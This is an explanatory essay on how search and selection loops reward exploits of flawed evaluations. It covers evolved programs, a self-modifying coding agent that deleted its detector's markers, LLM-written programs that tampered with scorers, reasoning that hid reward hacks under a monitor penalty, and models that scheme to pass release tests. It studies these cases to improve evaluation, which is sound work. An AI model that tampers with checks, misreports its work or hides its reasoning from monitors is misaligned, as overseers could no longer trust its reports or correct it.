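Networks that opened with a move to a distant square often won because this made their opponents crash. The opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square and ran out of memory, and the crash counted as a forfeit.

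The move was allowed and the scoring rule did not change, so this was gaming on a strict definition. It was close to tampering, though, because the score measured playing strength only if the opponents kept working. Any outer loop that scores candidates by their results against one another has this weakness, since disabling a rival counts as much as outplaying it.

### Networks selected to learn that did not learn

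The cases so far have no inner learning. Lehman and colleagues also describe a nested experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, in which evolution was the outer loop and each neural network could learn during its lifetime. The networks met a series of objects and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible each generation, so that networks would have to learn which ones to eat instead of inheriting that knowledge.

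Some networks scored highly with almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors received. The researchers examined them and found that food and poison always alternated. A network could therefore choose correctly by expecting the opposite of its last result, without learning anything about the objects. The outer loop had selected an exploit that made the intended inner learning unnecessary. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. The networks had not altered the test, so this was gaming too.

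### What the cases can establish

A single well-described case is enough to show that a candidate can exploit its evaluation without having a goal. Ofria's organisms, like Glucose, had no objective that concerned their evaluation, so variation and selection were enough to produce the exploit. Each time Ofria changed the filter to fix the problem, different behavior evolved, which is some evidence that the filter influenced what evolved.

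In digital evolution, a trait can also spread without raising the score. Programs that evolve over many generations tend to fill up with code that does nothing. This code makes random changes less likely to hit anything important, so a program's offspring more often keep its score. An outer loop could likewise spread an unwanted behavior that makes a candidate easier to copy successfully.

Blind search also has limits. In another Avida experiment, researchers looked for organisms that could compare two binary numbers digit by digit. The shortest program Ofria could write to do this was 19 lines long, and the chance that random mutation alone would produce it was about one in a thousand trillion trillion. Discover reports that the ability evolved in 23 of 50 runs when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, and never when they did not. An exploit that needs many steps is probably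 also unlikely to evolve unless some of the earlier steps raise fitness. Several of the exploits described here, such as returning an empty list or sleeping, are very simple.

Unlike the result of 23 in 50, the stories of exploits do not come with rates. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected what they call the "greatest hits". They did not count the experiments in which nothing unusual happened, which makes exploits look more common than they are. They also could not include exploits that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect. They conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution, but their collection can't show how common. They suggest a survey of researchers as a next step.

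Published papers would not settle the question either, because researchers usually report only the final, successful version of an experiment. Retellings can also omit details. Discover's account of Ofria's organisms, for example, ends with the first exploit and leaves out the later fixes.

Dharna and colleagues extended the collection to other kinds of machine learning, with 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. They published an open call and also approached people they thought had a suitable story, including some who had told them one in conversation. Sixteen accounts are new and come from the researchers involved. The other ten come from public sources such as papers and interviews, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes asked the original researchers for clarification. They list a source for each account, set direct quotations apart and offered contributors a chance to read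 the paper before its final release.

These checks make it more likely that each account matches what the researchers observed, but they do not include repeating the experiments. In one case, the researchers had not fully worked out how the exploit worked. The collection is also a poor basis for estimating how often such exploits occur, because the call was especially for behavior that could seem unsafe, such as exploiting a reward function.

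Dharna and colleagues find similar exploits under different search methods. Reinforcement learning later produced body designs that resembled Sims's falling creatures, which suggests that replacing evolution with gradient-based training does not remove an exploit if both methods optimize the same flawed score. In some of their other accounts, language models write the candidate programs, so the variation is no longer blind.

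## Exploited evaluators in program search driven by language models

When a language model writes the mutations, it can read the task, the parent program and sometimes the scoring code, so an exploit doesn't have to arise by chance. The exploit may come from the model's own tendencies, from selection among its proposals, or from both.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve searches for programs. A language model alters some of the better-scoring programs, using any advice from the user, and a fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. High-scoring programs then become starting points for later rounds.

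In the searches described here, the weights of the model that proposes changes stay fixed unless stated otherwise, so any tendency it has to exploit evaluators comes from its earlier training or its prompt. In the Price equation, this tendency belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term.

### A detector that lost its markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, which consists of the tools, prompts and procedures around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. The parent analyzes the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

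In a separate run of 150 rounds, the researchers tried to reduce invented tool use. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed although it had never run them. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert markers whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if the model also used tools in every call.

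One agent averaged 1.67 over three tasks. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the output. Deletion doesn't stop the model from inventing calls, but Zhang and colleagues count this agent as a partial solution without an exploit.

Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The underlying problem remained, but the detector could no longer identify it because the agent had tampered with the record that the detector used.

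A single edit produced this exploit, so selection can't explain how it arose. Comments in the edited code describe a switch to a more structured log format, so the model may have disabled the detector while tidying up. Whether or not it was deliberate, the change came from the proposer. Zhang and colleagues also found that exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the detector's code while modifying itself. They don't give rates, but hiding the code would not affect blind mutations.

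The scoring rule limited how far selection could spread the exploit. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was roughly proportional to its score and fell as it had more children. If both agents had the same number of children, the one that scored 2.0 would be only about 1.2 times as likely to become a parent as the one that scored 1.67.

Zhang and colleagues had better evidence that their main result was a real improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An exploit specific to SWE-bench would probably not have raised the agent's score on Polyglot.

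### Fooled judges

A learned model can also supply the score. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely, so that researchers can find its weaknesses. A classifier scored each prompt by the probability that the chatbot's response was unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but also prompts so unusual that the classifier misclassified safe responses as unsafe. Because these prompts also scored well, the search favored them and its archive filled with ineffective prompts.

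*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes switching to a judge that compares two responses, which was harder to fool. The judge, a large language model, decides which response is more unsafe and ignores the prompts that produced them. The researchers measured success with two other evaluators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, whose scores the search did not directly optimize. However, Llama Guard's scores influenced which types of prompt the search tried next.

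On 100 prompts and responses, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while the humans agreed with each other 83% of the time. A judge that agrees well with humans on average can still fail on rare inputs, and a search that optimizes against the judge will tend to find those inputs.

Selection was probably responsible for many of the exploits in this case, because the aim was to fool the chatbot, not the classifier. But text written to confuse one model may easily confuse another, so the task itself may have led to many of them.

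A similar case in the same collection points more toward the proposer. Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles that required specific skills, and another label the skills each puzzle needed. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model added code comments listing advanced skills that the puzzle supposedly required. The labeler repeated these lists even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. Hiding the comments from the labeler solved the problem. The prompt had asked for particular skills, so the model might have written such comments without any selection.

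### Programs that exploited their scorer

CloudCast is a task in which a program must plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, inspected programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written for it. Some of these programs searched the running software for the evaluator's own functions, so that they could test many plans and submit the best, instead of working out a plan from the information provided. They used the evaluator as an oracle but did not change how it worked.

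The score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Genuine programs reached at most about 0.01 (a cost of $99), while exploits typically scored above 0.015 (a cost below about $66), so the researchers discarded all results above 0.015. This cutoff would also discard a real breakthrough and keep any exploit that scored below it. Because they applied it after the search, it could not prevent exploits from becoming parents of later programs.

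*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a different flaw in its version of CloudCast. The evaluator calculated costs from price data that the program submitted with its plan, not from the original data. Some programs tampered with the prices, so the evaluator calculated only a fraction of the true cost. Running the programs again reproduced the false cost, so the researchers had to compare the submitted data with the original to detect the tampering.

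In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the mathematician Gergely Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to study singularities, which are points where a geometric shape crosses itself or is otherwise irregular. A standard procedure simplifies such shapes step by step. Bérczi wanted a function that measures the remaining complexity and falls as the procedure advances, which would help show that the procedure always ends. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluation by finding functions that used a signal of how long the procedure had been running, so they could fall steadily by counting steps without measuring complexity.

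Bérczi restricted the input to a fixed list of measurements of the current state and checked that identical inputs gave identical outputs. Some apparently perfect scores still came from weak tests or faulty scoring. Whenever a function passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases, and the test set grew from 71 singularities to 100. Work on the tests and scoring took more time than any other part of the project. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, also conclude that the choice of verifier is critical.

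### A test that would separate the levels

These reports describe exploits but do not include the comparison needed to tell the proposer's contribution from selection's. An experimenter could make that comparison by using the same model and task to produce three groups of programs:

1. Unselected proposals, which the model writes from the task description alone, without seeing any parents.
2. Survivors of a normal search.
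3. Programs from a search with a shuffled score, in which the system randomly reassigns scores among the candidates before it chooses parents.

An independent check would then count the exploits in each group. The unselected proposals would show how often the model exploits the evaluator by itself. The shuffled search is needed because an exploit can also spread without selection if the model keeps most of the parent program.

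For example, suppose that the model adds an exploit to 1% of programs whose parent had none, and keeps it in 90% of programs whose parent had one. Each round's programs replace those of the round before, and exploits always rank first. The normal search draws 70% of its parents from the top fifth of the ranking and 30% from the rest. In the long run, the shares are:

| Group | Share that exploits the evaluator |
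|---|---|
| Unselected proposals | 1% |
| Search with a shuffled score | 9% |
| Normal search, all programs | 85% |
| Normal search, programs chosen as parents | 94% |

The increase from 1% to 9% comes from copying alone. A comparison of only unselected proposals and survivors would wrongly attribute it to selection.

Scores can also influence the proposer directly, because many systems include earlier programs and their scores in the model's prompt. The model may then imitate an exploit because of its high score. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the scores used for selection in some runs and the scores shown to the model in others.

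### Studies that come near the test

Oved and colleagues compared selected and unselected programs. On each of five tasks, they ran 40 searches of 200 proposals with each of three search methods. They also had the same model, GPT-5-mini, write 8,000 independent programs per task. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions. The best program from one method seemed five times as good as independent sampling, but it scheduled only three. After the researchers removed such programs, that method's advantage on the task fell to 2%.

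In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Yet only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with a winner that left out transactions. An exploit with such a high score would win any run in which it appeared, so the model apparently produced it about once per 8,000 proposals. At that rate, 8,000 independent programs would contain about one such exploit on average, and there would be a 37% chance that they contained none.

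Oved and colleagues do not report how many there were. Their results are consistent with the model rarely producing this exploit and the search copying it many times once it appears. Without a control run that shuffles the scores, it is unclear how much of the copying was due to selection, since a program that appears early can leave many descendants by chance.

The choice of proposer may also affect how often the exploit appears. When the researchers repeated the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winners they checked left out transactions. If the two models found the exploit equally often, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

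*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) provides clearer evidence about the proposer. In its system, Vesper, a second agent reviewed each program and excluded exploits before they could become parents, so no flagged exploit had a flagged ancestor. GPT-5.2-Codex still produced exploits, which made up 7.8% of its programs in one setting and 16.6% in another where it could also look up past attempts. The cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini produced none in either setting, with about 90 to 100 programs per run.

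The search procedure was the same for both models, so the difference probably comes from the proposer. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, although they tested only two models, with two runs per setting. Some flagged programs may also have descended from exploits the reviewer missed.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on the same loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reproduce real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move the planted loopholes to fictional worlds. A language model proposed plans to maximize a score under the rules, without being told to look for loopholes. The researchers gave four methods the same number of attempts:

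- Single-pass sampling took all its plans from the unchanged model, without feedback.
- Iterative prompting used the unchanged model but showed it a growing list of patches against earlier exploits.
- Evolutionary prompt search had a language model recombine and mutate a population.
- Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights and also showed it the patches.

The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found at least once.

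| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, while evolutionary search did no better than unselected sampling. In the fictional worlds, unselected sampling found the most. The model could therefore find about half of the loopholes without selection or further training.

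These figures count each loophole once, however many plans use it, so selection may still make exploits more common. Some evidence suggests that selection speeds up discovery. On the real regulations, the first strategy that evolutionary search found covered an average of 43% of the known loopholes, compared with 34% for single-pass sampling. The study has no control with shuffled scores, and its loopholes are ways of gaming rules, not of tampering with the evaluation.

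Sakarvadia and colleagues ran searches that built on earlier programs and also had the model alter the same starting program many times independently, using equal token budgets for the two methods. They do not report how many CloudCast exploits came from each, but they may already have the data to compare them.

### How one inflated score takes over

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. For example, their system, Vesper, keeps five separate groups, called islands, of at most five programs each. It draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of the ranking, which on a full island is a single program. An exploit that ranks first would therefore be the parent of 70% of the island's new programs. Every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the top programs to neighboring islands, so the exploit can spread to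 the whole population.

Under this rule, only the exploit's rank matters. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, as in some of Sakarvadia and colleagues' searches, the size of the score matters too. Vesper's test task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634, but without screening, the system accepted scores above 10 billion. If one program in a population of 15 had such a score and the other 14 matched the human best, proportional selection would give those 14 together about a four in a billion chance of supplying the next parent.

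The remedy is to screen candidates before they can become parents. In Vesper, the reviewing agent reads each program's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The table shows results for runs in which agents could not look up past attempts.

| Model | Screening | Programs per run | Highest accepted score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
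| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Screening kept the absurd scores out but did not improve the best valid score. The stronger model's results with and without screening are identical to five decimal places, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening helped it. When agents could look up past attempts, the stronger model did slightly worse with screening. Screening also uses tokens, so the system could try fewer programs on the same budget.

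An inflated score therefore did not ruin the search here. The best valid program may have appeared before the exploits or on another island, or the model may have repaired an exploit it inherited. The researchers could also discard every score above 3 afterward, because they knew the true values are much lower. That would be harder for a problem whose best possible score is unknown, and screening would be more useful.

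A better evaluator may make screening less necessary. Oved and colleagues also used a circle-packing task, with an evaluator that validated each result, and found no exploits among 120 winners. Vesper's agents, by contrast, worked in the same folders as the evaluation code. But the two studies used different models, so the evaluator may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Selection against the screen

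One objection to screening is that the search will select for exploits that pass the screen. In the screened runs with a 7.8% exploit rate, the reviewer caught about 26 exploits per run. If a run produces 26 exploits and the screen has a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%. With a 99% detection rate, it is still 23%. An exploit that gets through keeps its inflated score and can dominate parent selection, and its descendants will tend to inherit whatever made it look legitimate.

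Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade a filter in this way even though no model guided their mutations. Developers who use a detector to choose among whole models face the same problem.

Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to 100 rounds in five of the environments based on real regulations, and patched each successful exploit. Later plans often kept the same underlying exploit but used wording that seemed to comply with the patches. When the researchers asked the model to criticize its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. The model could read the patches and was trained on the resulting rewards, so selection alone can't account for how the exploits adapted to the patches.

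In Vesper, a rejected program leaves no descendants, and a run produces only a few hundred programs. Selection for programs that evade the screen is therefore probably weaker than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure whether exploits became harder to detect as the search went on.

Designers can respond to exploits by changing the evaluator during the search. *Janus* (2026) has a language model write evaluator programs, evolves them alongside the programs they score, and recalibrates the evaluators using a limited number of real outcomes. If those outcomes reveal an exploit, it may lose its advantage when the evaluator changes.

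Another option is to keep one check outside the search loop. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) searched for reinforcement learning algorithms, and the researchers then read every winning program to look for reward hacking, violations of the test procedure and forbidden changes to settings. A final reading doesn't affect which programs become parents, so the search can't adapt to it. But by then, the search may already have used much of its budget on exploits.

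## Developers who choose among trained models

A final check on a search matters only if somebody acts on the result. Developers do so when they release the models that pass and discard the rest. The score they use may be a safety test result, a user survey rating or a place on a public leaderboard. Developers carry forward both the models and their training recipes, meaning the data, rewards and settings that produce a model.

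### Choosing with a test and training against it

Some alignment researchers argue that using a test for misalignment to choose among models is much safer than training models to pass it. A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intend. Suppose developers have a list of training recipes, and a recipe picked at random has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because a slight change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

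If the developers train 1,000 models from randomly picked recipes, they can expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 misaligned models | 90 | 810 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio of the pass rates:

(1 : 9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1 : 1

Only 18% of models pass, so the developers would have to train between five and six models on average to get one.

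Now suppose the developers change the training objective to penalize failing the test. Gradient descent will tend to make whatever small change removes the penalty, and that change leaves a misaligned model misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the aligned share stays near 10%. The 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% depends on a guess about how gradient descent behaves.

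Using a test to choose a model helps much less when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing model is aligned about 2% of the time. Passing three such tests with independent errors would raise this to about 7%.

Critics of the argument reply that it compares the two methods at a fixed base rate, although training on a test can change the base rate too. After a pass,

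odds of alignment = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test may lower the ratio to 1, where a pass carries no information, but still raise the odds before the test. In the example, it would have to raise the aligned share from 10% to more than 50% to beat selection. Critics think this could happen if a model's values form early and then persist, because pressure from the test could shape those values while the model is still too weak to fake a pass. The ratio can also fall below 1, which makes a pass evidence against alignment. This may happen, for instance, if a penalty for admitting mistakes falls mainly on honest models.

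Cost also matters, because a developer who can afford only one full-scale run cannot throw it away when it fails. Critics therefore suggest using good tests on cheap trial runs to find and drop bad recipes. That is probably better than drawing recipes at random until one passes, but the developer is then using the tests to search for a recipe instead of using them for a single check.

### Fresh runs and descended recipes

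The figure of 50% depends on every run being an independent draw. Real recipes come from the same small community and share many assumptions, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the second model is the first to pass, its chance is 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, its chance is about 1%. Developers who keep training models until one passes will always end up with a passing model, and it will be aligned 10% of the time, no more often than if they had trained against the test.

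A different problem arises because developers usually keep the recipe that tested best, revise it and test again. Small gains accumulate, as in any population under repeated selection. In the example, 81% of models are misaligned and fail. A revision can raise the pass rate by making some of these models aligned, or by making them misaligned in a way that the test misses. The pass rate is the same either way. If r is the share of the improvement that comes from real alignment, then once revisions have eliminated all the misaligned failures, the aligned share of passing models is (9 + 81r)/99.

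| Improvement that is real (r) | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% |

The outcome depends on which kind of revision is easier to find. If evasions are as easy to find as the original argument assumes, r is probably small. The aligned share also falls early. With r at 10%, it has dropped from 50% to 22% by the time revisions have eliminated half of the misaligned failures. Developers who read the failed tests closely may lower r further, because they learn what the test detects and can remove it from their training data without meaning to deceive anybody.

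Defenders of selection accept that validation in practice is not random sampling. But they point out that machine learning has long relied on validation data, and that models overfit it far less than they overfit their training data. This is a fair argument for accuracy, since a change that raises the validation score usually improves performance. Whether it also holds for tests of alignment depends on r, which nobody seems to have measured.

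### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has reported what happened when training pressure fell directly on something that developers use as a test. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its main figures:

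| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

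The 61% fall makes the change in openness look larger than it was. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80. Perhaps the model mentioned each hack more briefly.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start of this run and at most 64% at the end. Training had weakened the test but not made it useless, so the effect was milder than in the example where nearly every misaligned model learns to pass. Dragan and Popa cite this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

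Within a single run, and without developers choosing among models, the inner loop produced a model that apparently hacked more and hid more of its hacking. But developers could easily have made the problem worse. If they had chosen between the models from the start and end of the run by which one's reasoning mentioned hacking less often, they would have kept the later one.

### When choosing a high score makes a model worse

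Developers also select among single answers. In a common method, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a score picks one, and the model then trains on the winners. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, state when this kind of choice raises misalignment. Suppose that the model writes k answers independently, and let

η(s) = the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned

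If η never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring answer is misaligned at least as often as a random one, and a larger k can only increase that rate. Selection and a larger k can only reduce misalignment if η never rises with the score. This is because the highest score tends to rise with k, so the average value of η at that score moves in whichever direction η does. If η is flat, selection has no effect, just as it has none in the Price equation when fitness and the trait do not vary together.

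The same rule applies to choosing among whole models. In the earlier example, 50% of passing models and 98.8% of failing ones are misaligned, so η falls as the score rises. A developer who trains three models and picks one that passes, if any do, lowers the chance of choosing a misaligned model from 90% to 77%. With ten models, the chance falls to 57%. Training more models can't lower it below 50%, because the developer can't use the test to distinguish among models that pass.

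Africa and Mani then tested seven forms of consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer across different samples, phrasings or answer formats. They started from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave each one a fault by fine-tuning it on bad examples.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misconduct after training on, for example, risky financial advice) | 72% |
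| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer in arithmetic) | 25% |

Most of the evidence suggests that selection did not cause these changes. Misalignment varied by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers in most cases, so η was close to flat. In one model with a reward-hacking fault, Africa and Mani varied the number of candidate answers from 1 to 16. Training on a single answer, which involves no selection, reduced hacking as much, or nearly as much, as using any larger number. A control group that trained on one plain answer per prompt, without scores, hacked less in 70% of its runs. Africa and Mani infer that training on a model's own answers shifts its behavior with or without selection, though they do not claim a full causal account.

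Sycophancy may be an exception. It fell by 0.7 points in the control group, but rose by 4.2 points when the method chose the answer in which the model was most confident and by 7.8 when the model revised its own draft. Revision does not choose among candidates, so the larger increase is weak evidence about selection. Sycophancy also rose in a separate experiment in which an outside reward model picked the answers. The problem was concentrated in models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Among Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and hardly changed it in the tuned ones.

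Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy and reward hacking respond differently because sycophancy is stable while reward hacking takes many forms. Two models of different sizes wrote very similar sycophantic answers, but their reward hacks differed about ten times as much by a standard measure of distance. A method that favors agreement between models would therefore tend to keep the sycophancy and average out the reward hacks.

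### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Companies also select whole models by public vote. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed records of about two million such contests and found that the site let a few companies test many variants in private, publish the best one's score and withdraw the others. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

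Part of the gain from this practice is the winner's curse. Among 27 equally good variants, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues estimate by simulation that choosing the best of ten variants can raise a model's published score by about 100 points. This can happen without anyone altering a vote. The companies exploited the evaluation by deciding which scores the public would see, while the variants only answered prompts.

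A model can win because it was lucky or because it is good at pleasing voters, and collecting new votes on the winner would reveal only the luck. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. If so, a company that tests 27 variants and keeps the winner selects for persuasion, even if it never trained any of them to persuade.

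Some companies could also train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore rise on the leaderboard through the inner loop, the choice among variants, or both, and the published score alone is not enough to tell which.

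Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Publishing every score would let readers correct for luck, but it would not change what voters like.

### An update that users preferred

OpenAI met the same difficulty with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and withdrew it within days. The company explained in May 2025 that it usually tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into one model and evaluates that model for release. One change in the April update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes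 had together weakened the reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

The combined model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the user trial.

Both loops favored flattery here because the inner loop trained the model on users' ratings and the outer loop then tested it with users again. The release decision therefore could not correct the error from training. A held-out test protects against a training error only if it gives a low score to the behavior that training rewarded. The expert testers' impressions came closer to such a test, and OpenAI later committed to letting such concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

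It is unclear how much the outer loop contributed. OpenAI might have released the same model without the user trial, and it did not publish how its rejected candidates behaved. Comparing accepted and rejected changes would show whether the company had been selecting for flattery over several updates.

### Poor methods that spread without cheating

A model of scientific research shows how far selection among organizations can go when no member tries to exploit anything. Smaldino and McElreath, in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and earn credit mainly by publishing positive results. Each laboratory has a level of effort e, which makes its studies more careful and also slower. Its rate of false positives is

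α = W / (1 + (1 − W) · e)

where W is its power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. At every step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

With power W at 0.8 and effort e at 75, the false-positive rate α is the conventional 5%. At the minimum effort of 1, it is 67%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a careful laboratory gets positive results from 12.5% of its studies and a careless one from 68%. About 88% of the careless laboratory's positive results would be false. The careless laboratory also completes more studies. Over many generations, effort fell toward the minimum and most published findings became false.

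In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, no laboratory changes its own methods, so none could be responding to incentives. Selection is based on publication records, which favors careless laboratories, and new laboratories copy their methods faithfully enough for carelessness to accumulate. When Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories repeat one another's studies and punished those whose findings failed to replicate, the decline in rigor slowed but did not stop.

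The simulation is a closer parallel to recipe selection than to a single release decision. If teams at an AI company adopted whatever methods had recently scored well, methods that overfit the evaluations would spread even if every team used the evaluations in good faith. The parallel is weaker where teams can check a recipe directly on work they care about, because a bad coding model will frustrate its users within a day, while a false discovery may survive in a journal for years.

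### What release decisions favor inside a model

The examples so far concern behavior that developers can in principle observe. The behavioral selection model is a theory for predicting the motives behind that behavior. It analyzes cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that affect what the system does. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it produces causes training, or developers, to keep the pattern. To judge how strongly a process favors a pattern, one graphs the causes of a model's release, works out which actions the pattern would lead to, and estimates how much those actions help the pattern survive.

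For example, if developers choose among checkpoints by reading a log file that training does not use, the graph needs an arrow from "log tampering" to "release".

If training rewards alone decided which motives survive, three kinds would do equally well. A system could want reward itself, or something close to it such as continued influence. It could have a long-term goal and seek reward so that it is released and can pursue that goal, which researchers call scheming. Or it could have a set of narrower drives, such as passing tests in code and pleasing users in conversation, that together earn the highest reward. The motive developers intend does slightly worse wherever the reward is flawed.

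Tests before release change this ranking. For example, developers can credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something plainly harmful and see what it does.

| What the system wants | Response to the offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | Developers notice and retrain it |
| To remain in use | Declines | Passes |
| A long-term goal that release would serve | Declines | Passes |
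| A patchwork of narrower aims | Depends on which aim the offer triggers | Uncertain |
| What its developers intend | Declines | Passes |

Release decisions therefore select against simple reward-seeking, but they do not filter out a system that seeks release and recognizes the test. Against such a system, MONA offers less protection than its proof might suggest, because a system that already seeks release has just as much reason to win approval as to win reward.

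Critics doubt that fitness predicts so much, because training explores only some behavior. A system penalized early for a crude exploit may never try the subtle version that would have been rewarded. Current models often finish training without finding hacks that would have earned more reward, and much of their behavior still reflects the text they first learned from. Proponents mostly agree, and treat selection like evidence in Bayes' rule that shifts an earlier distribution of likely motives but does not replace it.

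Researchers disagree more sharply about how common scheming should be. Very many long-term goals would lead a system to seek release, and some researchers see this as a reason to expect a trained system to have one of them. Others answer that the number of possible goals is irrelevant without some account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Scheming also puts a system at a disadvantage, because it has to reason about its situation at every step, and developers may catch and remove it if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity.

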